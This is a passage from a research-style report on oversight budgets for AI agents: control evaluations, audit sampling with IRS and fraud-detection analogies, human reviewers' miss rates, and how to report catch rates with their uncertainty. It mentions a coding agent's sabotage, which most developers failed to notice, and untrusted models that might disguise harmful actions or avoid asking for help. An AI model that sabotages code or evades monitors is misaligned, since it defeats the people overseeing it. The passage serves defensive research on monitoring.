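3. Use many more sections than the agent has requests for help, but many fewer than there are steps. The agent then has to guess in most sections, and it guesses often enough for the small risks to add up.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But if the agent asks for help 1,000 times, at least 9,000 sections remain unknown, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

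The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that asks at a fixed rate of 1%, because that counts as asking constantly, but this rate can still be far too low. With 10,000 requests and 20,000 sections, at least half the sections remain unknown, and the same calculation gives the agent about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When the agent can learn to ask less

The proof requires a mentor whose choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. Real mentors usually follow rules that an agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues showed that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if there were no danger.

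The VC dimension of a policy class is one measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy to match each possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of policies of the form "flag any spot larger than a certain size" has a VC dimension of 1, because some of these policies flag a given spot and others don't, but none flags the smaller of two spots without also flagging the larger. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

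A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning that nobody can concentrate them too heavily on particular cases. For example, the limit might be that a region containing 1% of all possible situations comes up at most 10% of the time. Without such a limit, an adversary could keep choosing spots larger than any the agent knew to be safe and smaller than any it knew to be dangerous.

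When an adversary can choose each situation exactly, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force the best learner to make. The size rule above doesn't meet this stricter requirement, because there is always another size between any two sizes.

Their algorithm limits how many mistakes it makes by giving a weight to each policy the mentor might be following, asking for help at random steps, and lowering the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also checks before acting whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. As runs get longer, the algorithm requires closer similarity, and the total added risk and the rate of asking both fall to zero.

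### Worlds that cannot be reset

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions permanently close off others. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which before choosing.

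How much regret a final mistake adds depends on how regret is defined. Some researchers compare the agent with a good policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent behind the bad door would then have no further regret, since nothing it could do would help. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so choosing the wrong door adds to the agent's regret at every later step.

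They proved that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. They split the regret into the loss from reaching worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. An agent that reaches a state the mentor would have avoided can lose at most one unit of reward per step, or T units over T steps. The probability of reaching such a state falls to zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too. The agent also asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

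The guarantee takes effect very slowly if situations differ in many ways. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation:

| Dimensions, n | Share of steps with a request, T = 1 million | Share of steps with a request, T = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
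| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With ten dimensions, the formula doesn't reach 1% until the agent has taken 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an idealised agent that is pessimistic about the unknown and leaves exploration to its mentors. Its regret compared with the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), and it consults mentors less and less often. The paper also proves that the agent never takes certain simple kinds of unsafe action unless a mentor would.

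### The assumptions behind each score

Standard regret assumes that losses average out. In the random settings where a small query budget works best, it also assumes that the world doesn't react to the agent's queries. Confidence-budget matching relaxes the assumption about reactions, and using the product of payoffs removes the assumption about averaging. All of these results still assume a cooperative agent that queries when its algorithm tells it to.

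A control evaluation assumes an uncooperative agent and counts a single successful attack as a failure. Its weak point is that it also assumes the red team's attacks are as good as the model's own would be. Its score covers only one attempt, while a deployed model might make many. At 90% safety, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, so the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is only 35%. If every failed attempt is caught and people shut the model down after the first one, its overall chance of success stays at 10%.

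Guarantees that depend on the agent asking for help don't carry over directly to untrusted models, because a model with harmful goals has no reason to ask. Evaluators could run the test for unfamiliar situations themselves and audit whatever it flagged, but those audits would count against the same audit budget.

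## Can the same audit both catch a bad action and teach?

Auditing a suspicious action may stop harm, while auditing an ordinary-looking one may reveal a kind of harm that the monitor misses. People with a fixed number of audits have to divide them between these aims. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same problem with tax returns, and research on its audits has measured the tradeoff.

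### Two kinds of tax audit

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) studies how the IRS chooses which tax returns to audit. Operational audits target returns that probably under-report tax, in order to recover money. Research audits examine a random sample of returns almost line by line. From 2006 to 2014, the IRS did about 12,800 to 15,600 research audits a year, out of more than 130 million returns.

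The IRS used the research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to train the risk model that helps select returns for operational audits. It did not use the results of operational audits in the risk model or in its estimate of how much individuals misreport, even though operational audits are far more numerous. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence* page, the agency closed 497,621 audits of all kinds in fiscal 2025.

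A lot of the effort in random audits goes to checking honest people. In most of those years, more than half of the research audits did not change the tax owed.

The IRS samples some groups, such as people with high incomes, more heavily than others, so its research sample is random only within groups. In 2014, the average research audit found $5,024 of misreporting. Weighting each return by the number of returns it represented lowered the average to $1,218, so the unweighted figure overstated misreporting about fourfold.

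### Why suspicious cases are a biased sample

Operational audits would distort the estimate much more. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and people use the bell-curve monitor with a 1% audit budget. They audit 99 honest actions and 37 harmful ones, so 27% of the audited actions are harmful, compared with 1% of all actions. The audit records omit the other 63 harmful actions, so a monitor trained on those records would have no examples of them.

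This kind of error can perpetuate itself. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Suppose an insurer believes that 10% of claims in one group and 2% in another group of the same size are fraudulent, but the true rate in the second group is 20%. If it investigates only the first group, it will never learn that its estimate for the second is wrong.

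Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk. Out of 100 investigations, about 17 would then fall in the second group and find about three frauds, which would start to correct the insurer's belief. In their simulations, the usual strategy could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, while the random one appeared to learn it, though they have not proved that it always does.

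### Weighting by the chance of selection

If auditors know each item's chance of selection, they can correct an estimate by dividing each finding by that chance. A harmful action that had a 1-in-50 chance of an audit counts as 50 harmful actions. In general,

estimated total harm = sum over audited items of (harm found ÷ chance of selection).

The estimate is unbiased because an item with harm r and selection chance p adds r/p to it with probability p, and nothing otherwise, so the item's average contribution is p × r/p = r. Auditors can therefore favour suspicious items as strongly as they like, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

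A fixed threshold breaks that condition. Actions below it are never audited, so no weighting of the audited actions can make up for their absence.

The same weights can correct the data used to train a model. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that when an algorithm selects examples with known probabilities, the bias in its selection is known exactly. The method in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) used such weights and still needed fewer labels than ordinary training on many problems. But Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that although the correction usually improved the statistical estimates, the uncorrected bias sometimes helped a model perform well on new data.

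### One set of audits for both aims

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single set of audits could both recover money and estimate misreporting. They call the problem an optimize-and-estimate bandit. Each tax return is an option, and its reward is the extra tax an audit finds. Every year, the agent picks a batch of returns to audit and then estimates the average reward across all returns, including the unaudited ones. It may never see the same taxpayer twice, so it has to predict rewards from the roughly 500 figures on each return.

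To score the agent, the researchers needed to know what an audit of every return would find, so they treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and hid the results from the agent. The agent could pick 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, so its choices for 2008 relied on results from 2006, and its picks in the first two years were random. The researchers repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

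Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, worked as follows in its best settings:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agent spends 80% of its budget, or 480 audits, on the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It sorts the remaining returns into bins by predicted risk.
4. For each of the other 120 audits, it draws a bin at random, favouring the riskier bins, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
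5. It weights the results of those 120 audits by the inverse of their chance of selection. The top 480 were certain to be picked, so each counts once.

In the table, bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and typical error also includes their scatter from one run to the next.

| How the agent chose and estimated | Tax found | Bias | Typical error | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
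| Highest predictions only, estimate from the model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bins, settings that favour money | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, settings that favour accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
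| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Combining the two aims lost little tax revenue. Adaptive bins found 5% to 7% less tax than auditing only the highest predictions, a difference that could be due to chance, and they found more than three times as much as random audits. They also removed nearly all the bias from the estimates, though any single estimate could still be far off.

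The smallest typical error came from a biased method, which audited 10% at random and estimated the rest with a model. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bins, because US government agencies often need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. The guarantee would matter even more with an untrusted AI model, because a model-based estimate relies on predictions about unchecked actions, and an untrusted model might make harmful actions look ordinary.

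Picking only the highest predictions found the most tax, which seems to contradict the warning from Revelas and colleagues. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the tax data were so noisy and changeable that the agent explored by accident, but they warn that accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population. On steadier census data, a method that explored on purpose found the most.

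The targeted audits also helped train the risk model. Training it only on the random audits reduced the tax found by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million over the whole period, though some of that loss may be due to having fewer examples. The study assumed that every audit takes the same effort, and it left out deterrence.

The IRS has since moved towards a mixed sample. It cut its research sample from about 14,000 returns for 2015 to 4,000 for 2017, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. For 2021, it chose 1,500 returns at random within groups and 2,500 because an audit was likely to change the tax owed by a large amount. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax-gap estimate less certain, and that they were exploring ways to add data from operational audits. The IRS had adopted the new method without a plan for evaluating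 it.

The IRS's audit budget has come under more pressure since then. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the agency had 17,517 auditing and collections staff in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024.

### Splitting 100 audits

Henderson and colleagues point out that content moderators have the same two aims, removing the worst posts and estimating how many bad ones remain. People who audit an AI agent could similarly divide their budget between the two.

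Suppose auditors can check 100 of 10,000 actions. If they check the 100 that the bell-curve monitor rates most suspicious, they catch a lone harmful action about 37% of the time. If they check the 80 most suspicious and 20 random ones from the other 9,920, the catch rate falls to about 34%. The loss is small because the 20 targeted audits they gave up were the least likely to find the harmful action. The random audits add only about 0.1 percentage points to the catch rate.

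Each of the 9,920 actions has a 1-in-496 chance of a random audit, so each random audit represents 496 actions. If one of the 20 randomly audited actions is harmful, the best estimate is that about 496 of the 9,920 are, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 2,470. If none of the 20 is harmful, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the number is below about 1,380.

When harm is very rare, the estimate is still unbiased but almost useless. If exactly one of the 9,920 actions is harmful, the estimate will be 496 with probability 1/496 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, the correct answer, but every individual estimate is wrong.

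Random audits become more informative as they add up. After 50 batches of 10,000 actions, people will have done 1,000 random audits. If they find no harm in any of them, and the agent's behaviour has stayed the same throughout, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the actions outside the targeted audits are harmful. But the catch rate in each batch stays at 34% unless somebody uses the results to improve the monitor.

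### Apple tasting

Auditors find out whether an action was harmful only if they audit it. Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to an imaginary packaging plant, where a learner tries to spot bad apples by eye but has to taste an apple to find out whether it is good. Spam filters have the same difficulty. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Apple Tasting* that users often don't check emails classed as spam, so the filter doesn't learn about its mistakes there.

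The learner makes a mistake when it audits an honest action or lets a harmful one pass. Suppose exactly one of very many kinds of action is harmful. If the learner always found out afterwards whether an action was harmful, it could let everything pass until the first harmful action, then audit only that kind, and make only one mistake.

If only audits reveal the truth, the learner has to check actions that it would otherwise let pass:

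1. If it audits each action with probability q, it wastes about q × T audits over T actions.
2. The harmful kind gets past it about 1/q times before the first catch.
3. The total, qT + 1/q, is smallest when q = 1/√T, which gives about 2√T mistakes.

For 10,000 actions, q is 1%, and the learner makes up to about 200 mistakes, half of them wasted audits and half missed harm. Raman and colleagues cite a guarantee from 2000 that gives the same figure. They also proved that if one of the rules the learner is considering is exactly right, the learner's worst-case number of mistakes stays constant, grows as √T or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, the √T case never occurs.

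This calculation treats a wasted audit and a missed harmful action as equally bad. If missing a harmful action were 100 times worse, the best audit rate would rise to 10%, but the learner would still miss about ten harmful actions before its first catch, which is acceptable only if the stakes are low.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes STAP, an algorithm that adjusts the rate as it learns. When STAP would otherwise skip an item, it still inspects it with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of items inspected. With no mistakes, the rate is 10% after 100 inspections and 1% after 10,000. Three mistakes would double either rate.

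An auditor who reviews a complete record can also choose which action to look at next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses learners with this freedom. In some problems, their mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. But if one unknown kind of action is harmful, mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of items. For example, suppose 10,000 actions consist of 100 kinds with 100 copies each. Auditing one copy of every kind wastes up to 99 audits, while skipping a kind risks missing all 100 of its copies.

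### When an audit becomes a reward query

An audit works as a reward query if its result changes what a learner does later. Developers could retrain the agent, using the auditor's verdict as a reward. They could also retrain the monitor on the audited actions, in which case the monitor is the learner. Either way, retraining helps only if similar harm would otherwise recur.

A score that counts only catches would favour spending all 100 audits on the most suspicious actions, because that catches 37% rather than 34%. It would leave out the estimate of how much harm gets past the monitor and any improvement from retraining. If retraining widened the gap between the bell-curve monitor's average scores for honest and harmful actions from 2 to just 2.08, the 80 targeted audits would catch 37% by themselves. With a gap of 2.2, they would catch 42%. If the monitor reached that gap after one batch,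 the average catch rate over ten batches would be 41%.

The catch rate can fall when retraining makes the agent safer. Suppose an agent takes 80 obviously harmful actions, of which audits catch 90%, and 20 subtly harmful ones, of which they catch 10%. The catch rate is 74%, and 26 harmful actions go undetected. If retraining eliminates only the obvious ones, the catch rate drops to 10%, but the number of undetected harmful actions also falls, to 18.

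## How reliable and how plentiful are human audits?

A catch rate counts every audited attack as caught, and Ye and Benton treated their expert model's grades as correct by definition. Human reviewers make mistakes, and they have so little time that companies now leave most of the checking to AI.

### How many cases people see

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), an AI monitor reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a severity level to anything suspicious. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation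 reached the highest level.

That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories, while control experiments typically assume that people can audit one honest action in 100. The units differ because a conversation may contain several trajectories. But even if each of the 1,000 conversations contained ten trajectories, out of a total of 20 million, the alerts would cover only one trajectory in 2,000.

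OpenAI's alerts depended on severity, not on how much time reviewers had, so the low number doesn't prove that a 1% audit budget is infeasible. Auditing 1% of 20 million trajectories would mean 200,000 audits in five months. That would take about 45 people working full-time at ten minutes per audit, or more than 250 at an hour per audit.

With a smaller audit budget, a monitor has to be much better to catch the same share of harmful actions. If people could audit only one honest action in 10,000, the bell-curve monitor would catch 4% of harmful actions instead of 37%. To catch 37% again, its average scores for honest and harmful actions would have to be 3.4 apart instead of 2.

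OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in real use. The monitor flagged everything that employees reported independently, but employees report only what they notice. It covered more than 99.9% of traffic, but the rest could still be up to 20,000 trajectories out of 20 million.

Anthropic also relied on AI when it looked for security incidents involving its models. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work.

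### Review when output doubles

Software teams often try to have a person review nearly every change, so they start with a much larger review budget. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes).

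By April 2026, each active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company also had more developers, so the total was 3.1 times as high. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
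| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

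This company's audit budget would be 68% if a silent approval counts as an audit and 21% if only a written comment does. The true figure is probably in between, since some reviewers read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so there was no sudden, large drop in quality. But developers reverse only the mistakes they notice. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written changes without scrutiny. These changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other changes by the same author in the same month.

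Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. But between early 2024 and mid-2026, comments per thousand lines fell by 54% for those changes and by 64% for changes with signs of AI use. For accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter, people reviewed under 30% of the changes, down from about 50%. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop came from changes in the mix of projects.

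Bodkin and colleagues propose checking directly whether people understand the work they approve. An independent auditor would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to answer without AI help. If they failed, the company would pause any release that depended on that work.

### How often people miss rare targets

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can overlook harm, especially if it is rare. In a 2005 visual search study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

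A monitor makes harmful actions more common among the actions people audit, but they are often still rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor using the bell-curve monitor with a 1% budget will see one harmful action in about 270 audits. That is rarer than the targets in the 2005 experiment.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but it found no reliable sign that rarity made them worse at telling targets from everything else.

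Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of honest and harmful actions follows two bell curves, with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1. If the reviewer reports every action above a threshold of 1.52, they miss 7% of harmful actions and wrongly report 6% of honest ones. Raising the threshold to 2.48 increases misses to 30% and cuts false reports to 0.7%, though the reviewer can tell harmful actions from honest ones as well as before.

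The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right. With rare targets, this feedback nearly always confirms that nothing was there. Auditors seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how often they miss targets. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that some weaker results were never published. But the results could also understate the shift for very rare targets, because shifts were larger when target frequency dropped further, and few of the studies used targets as rare as 1%.

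Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists. It also describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing misses, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. An operator could imitate this by planting known examples of harm among the audits, but checking them would take reviewers' time.

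Code takes longer to review than an image, and harm in it can be harder to recognise. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers each spent about five hours working with a coding agent, and 94% failed to detect its sabotage. In a version with a safety monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code despite the warnings. Those developers were trying to finish a task, so an auditor looking only for harm would probably miss less.

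### What misses do to the catch rate

If auditors miss a share m of the harmful actions they check, then

share of harmful actions caught = catch rate × (1 − m).

A 30% miss rate lowers the bell-curve monitor's 37% to 26%. Getting back to 37% would take about 270 human audits per 10,000 honest actions instead of 100.

Auditors' misses reduce safety most when the monitor is good. Even if people audited every action, they would catch only 70% of the harmful ones. For the agent with a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe per action and a monitor that flags 99% of harmful actions, the same 30% miss rate lowers the chance of getting through 10,000 actions safely from 99% to 74%.

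A second reviewer can catch harmful actions that the first one misses, but the same number of reviews then covers half as many actions. Suppose two people independently check each of the 50 most suspicious honest-looking actions, instead of one person checking 100, and either can stop an action. The audit budget falls to 0.5%, which lowers the catch rate to 28% before accounting for reviewer error. Both reviewers miss the same harmful action 9% of the time, so they catch 28% × 91%, or 26%, almost exactly what single reviews of 100 actions would achieve.

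With this monitor, double review catches more harmful actions than single review only if each reviewer misses more than about 32% of the harmful actions they check. At the 56% miss rate from the coding experiment, single review would catch 16% of harmful actions and double review 19%.

Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If the second reviewer missed half of what the first missed, double reviews would catch 24%. How much a second reviewer helps therefore depends on why people miss things. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. Two people's attention rarely lapses at the same moment, so a second reviewer should help with those misses. A second reviewer would help less if both had become equally reluctant to report harm, or if neither knew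 what the harm looked like.

Auditors also wrongly stop some honest actions. This hardly matters in a control evaluation, because with a 1% audit budget, auditors who wrongly stopped 5% of the honest actions they checked would stop only 0.05% of all honest actions.

### Wrong answers to a learning agent

False alarms matter more to a learner because it learns something false from each one. In the earlier comparison of methods A and B, suppose reviewers report the opposite of what happened in a random 30% of cases. Method A then appears to succeed 54% of the time instead of 60%, and B 46% instead of 40%. With a hundred checks, an evaluator would identify the better method about 79% of the time, down from 98%.

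The agent can compensate for the errors with more checks. The errors shrink the apparent difference from 20 percentage points to 8, so the agent needs (20/8)², or 6.25, times as many checks. About 625 checks bring the chance back to 98%. Each check can be on a new action, whereas an auditor who wants to make up for a possible miss has to look at the same action again.

Repeating audits doesn't remove a systematic error. Suppose reviewers always judge A correctly but mistake half of B's failures for successes, perhaps because B hides them. B then appears to succeed 70% of the time. The agent picks B about 85% of the time after 100 checks, and almost always after 1,000.

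### How many queries a systematic error requires

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives limits for feedback that is systematically biased in a fixed share of contexts, α. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in those contexts, where the best action in one world is wrong in the other. In those contexts, people's answers favour a given action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Answers about all other contexts are coin tosses, so they don't help the learner tell which world it is in.

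Write γ for the average loss from choosing the policy that suits the wrong world, and η for the loss the learner is willing to accept. If the learner has to query contexts as they come, it needs at least

ln(γ/4η) / (α × κ)

queries. Here κ measures how much one answer from an affected context reveals. It equals 4ε × atanh(2ε), where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and is roughly 8ε² when ε is small. Halving the share of affected contexts doubles the number of queries, and halving the lean in the answers roughly quadruples it.

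Now suppose something flags the affected contexts. The learner can skip the rest and go with the majority of the answers it gets. It then needs only

ln(γ/η) / (2ε²)

answers, and α has dropped out. The learner still has to wait for affected contexts to turn up, so it goes through 1/α times as many contexts as it asks about.

For example, let 1% of contexts be affected, let answers there split 60 to 40, and let the acceptable loss be a hundredth of γ:

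| What the learner does | Answers needed | Contexts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Queries every context, best conceivable method | at least 4,000 | at least 4,000 |
| Queries every context and takes a simple majority | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Queries only affected contexts, with perfect flags | 230 | 23,000 |
| Queries flagged contexts, with flags as accurate as the bell-curve monitor at b = 1% | 3,100 | 230,000 |

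The simple majority does badly because random answers dilute a 60–40 split to 50.1–49.9. With the imperfect flags, 27% of the flagged contexts are affected, which cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of more than 700.

These results hold only if reviewers tend to favor different options in the two worlds. If reviewers preferred whatever looked clean, regardless of which option was better, they would give the same answers in both worlds. No number of queries to those reviewers could tell the worlds apart, even with perfect flags. The flags would still be useful, because an operator could send the affected contexts to a better judge.

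Gaikwad suggests building flags from cases where two preference models disagree, or where a model's predictions differ from a small audited set. But models that learned from the same reviewers may repeat those reviewers' mistakes and agree on the wrong answer. The audited set would reveal this error only if its auditors could recognise what the reviewers had missed.

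## How should a budgeted safety score be reported?

Even with perfect reviewers, a safety score would be uncertain, because evaluators calculate it from a limited number of runs. They should report how large that uncertainty is. They also have to choose what to hold fixed: the number of checks, the price of a check, or the risk that the operator will accept.

### Sampling error

Suppose evaluators set a 1% threshold on 3,000 honest actions. Only 30 of them score above it, and in another sample of 3,000 the count could easily have been 25 or 35. The share of honest work that people actually audit may therefore be anywhere from about 0.65% to 1.35%. The bell-curve monitor's catch rate is 31% at the lower budget and 42% at the higher one.

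Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this problem with the same two bell curves. They drew 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that no more than 5% of its ordinary cases scored above it. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%.

Their remedy is a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below a chosen level, such as 5%. With 3,000 honest actions and a 1% budget, evaluators would put the threshold just below the 20th-highest score instead of the 30th, which would lower the bell-curve monitor's catch rate from 37% to about 32%. With fewer than 299 honest actions, no threshold gives this assurance, because there is more than a 5% chance that none of them falls in the true top 1% of honest scores.

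The catch rate has its own error. If audits catch 37 of 100 attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 47%. That interval comes from Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed share, n is the number of attacks and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but less reliable in small samples. In simulations with 100 test questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when the observed share is 0% or 100%. If a monitor caught 100 attacks out of 100, the interval would contain only 100%, even though a monitor that misses 3% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row.

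These calculations treat every attack as an independent trial. If a red team writes ten variants of each of ten ideas, the variants will tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of variants per idea and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, 100 attacks carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval around 37% widens to roughly 25% to 51%. An expert who makes a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last, has completed one trial by Kaur's count. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of trials.

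Reporting only the lowest catch rate among several attacks biases the result downward. If audits truly catch each of five attacks 37% of the time, and evaluators run each attack 100 times, the lowest of the five measured rates will average about 31%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by rerunning the attack with the lowest rate and reporting only the new runs.

The claims that a clean record supports about repeated attempts also depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task. Evaluators start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If a failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task within 169 step attempts is at most 1%. If the agent would keep its progress, they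 can make the same claim for only 10 step attempts.

### Fixing the budget

Most control evaluations fix the budget and report safety. This suits an operator with a set number of reviewers, and it makes monitors easy to compare. But a score at one budget doesn't show whether the last few audits were worth doing. Suppose a much better monitor separates the average scores of honest and harmful actions by 5 standard deviations instead of 2. With 10 audits per 10,000 honest actions, people would catch 97% of harmful actions. With 100 audits, a 1% budget, they would catch 99.6%. A report that gave only the second figure would make all 100 audits look necessary.

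Merlis and colleagues object to hard caps for a similar reason, arguing that a cap "encourages exhausting the budget whenever possible", however much burden the queries impose. A recommendation system's request for a rating annoys the user even when the cap allows it, so the system should ask only when it expects to learn something. When the cap is high, a confidence-budget matching algorithm queries in every round, though far fewer queries might identify the best option. Merlis and colleagues therefore report the number of queries and the regret as two separate results.

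*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models spend more when they are allowed to. The models answered questions using tools with stated prices, from 18 units for a keyword search to 260 for a deep research agent. On 72 of the tasks, a cheap search was enough. The table shows the average amount each model spent on those tasks.

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
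|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three spent more as the budget grew, and two of them overspent the smallest budget on average. The extra money rarely went where it was needed. On 115 other tasks that required deep research, GPT-5.4 never used it when the budget was too small to cover its cost. As the budget rose well past the amount needed, GPT-5.4 used deep research only once and then three times.

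Newer models have since overtaken these three, and each ran only once per task at each budget. The results support the objection only indirectly, because the tools supplied evidence for an answer rather than a true reward. In a control evaluation, the objection holds regardless of how the model tends to behave, because the evaluators set the threshold to use the whole budget.

Wu and colleagues also show how an average can hide a poor spending rule. A scripted agent that always bought deep research succeeded on 76% of all tasks, but only 12% of those where the right choice was to save money or stop.

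### Putting a price on each check

An operator who can name a price for each check doesn't need a cap. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study an AI agent that either acts on its own prediction or passes the decision to a person. Passing it on always costs some labour, c_l. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and c_w if it is wrong, so with a probability p of being right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. The two options cost the same when

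p = 1 − c_l/c_w.

If an error is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

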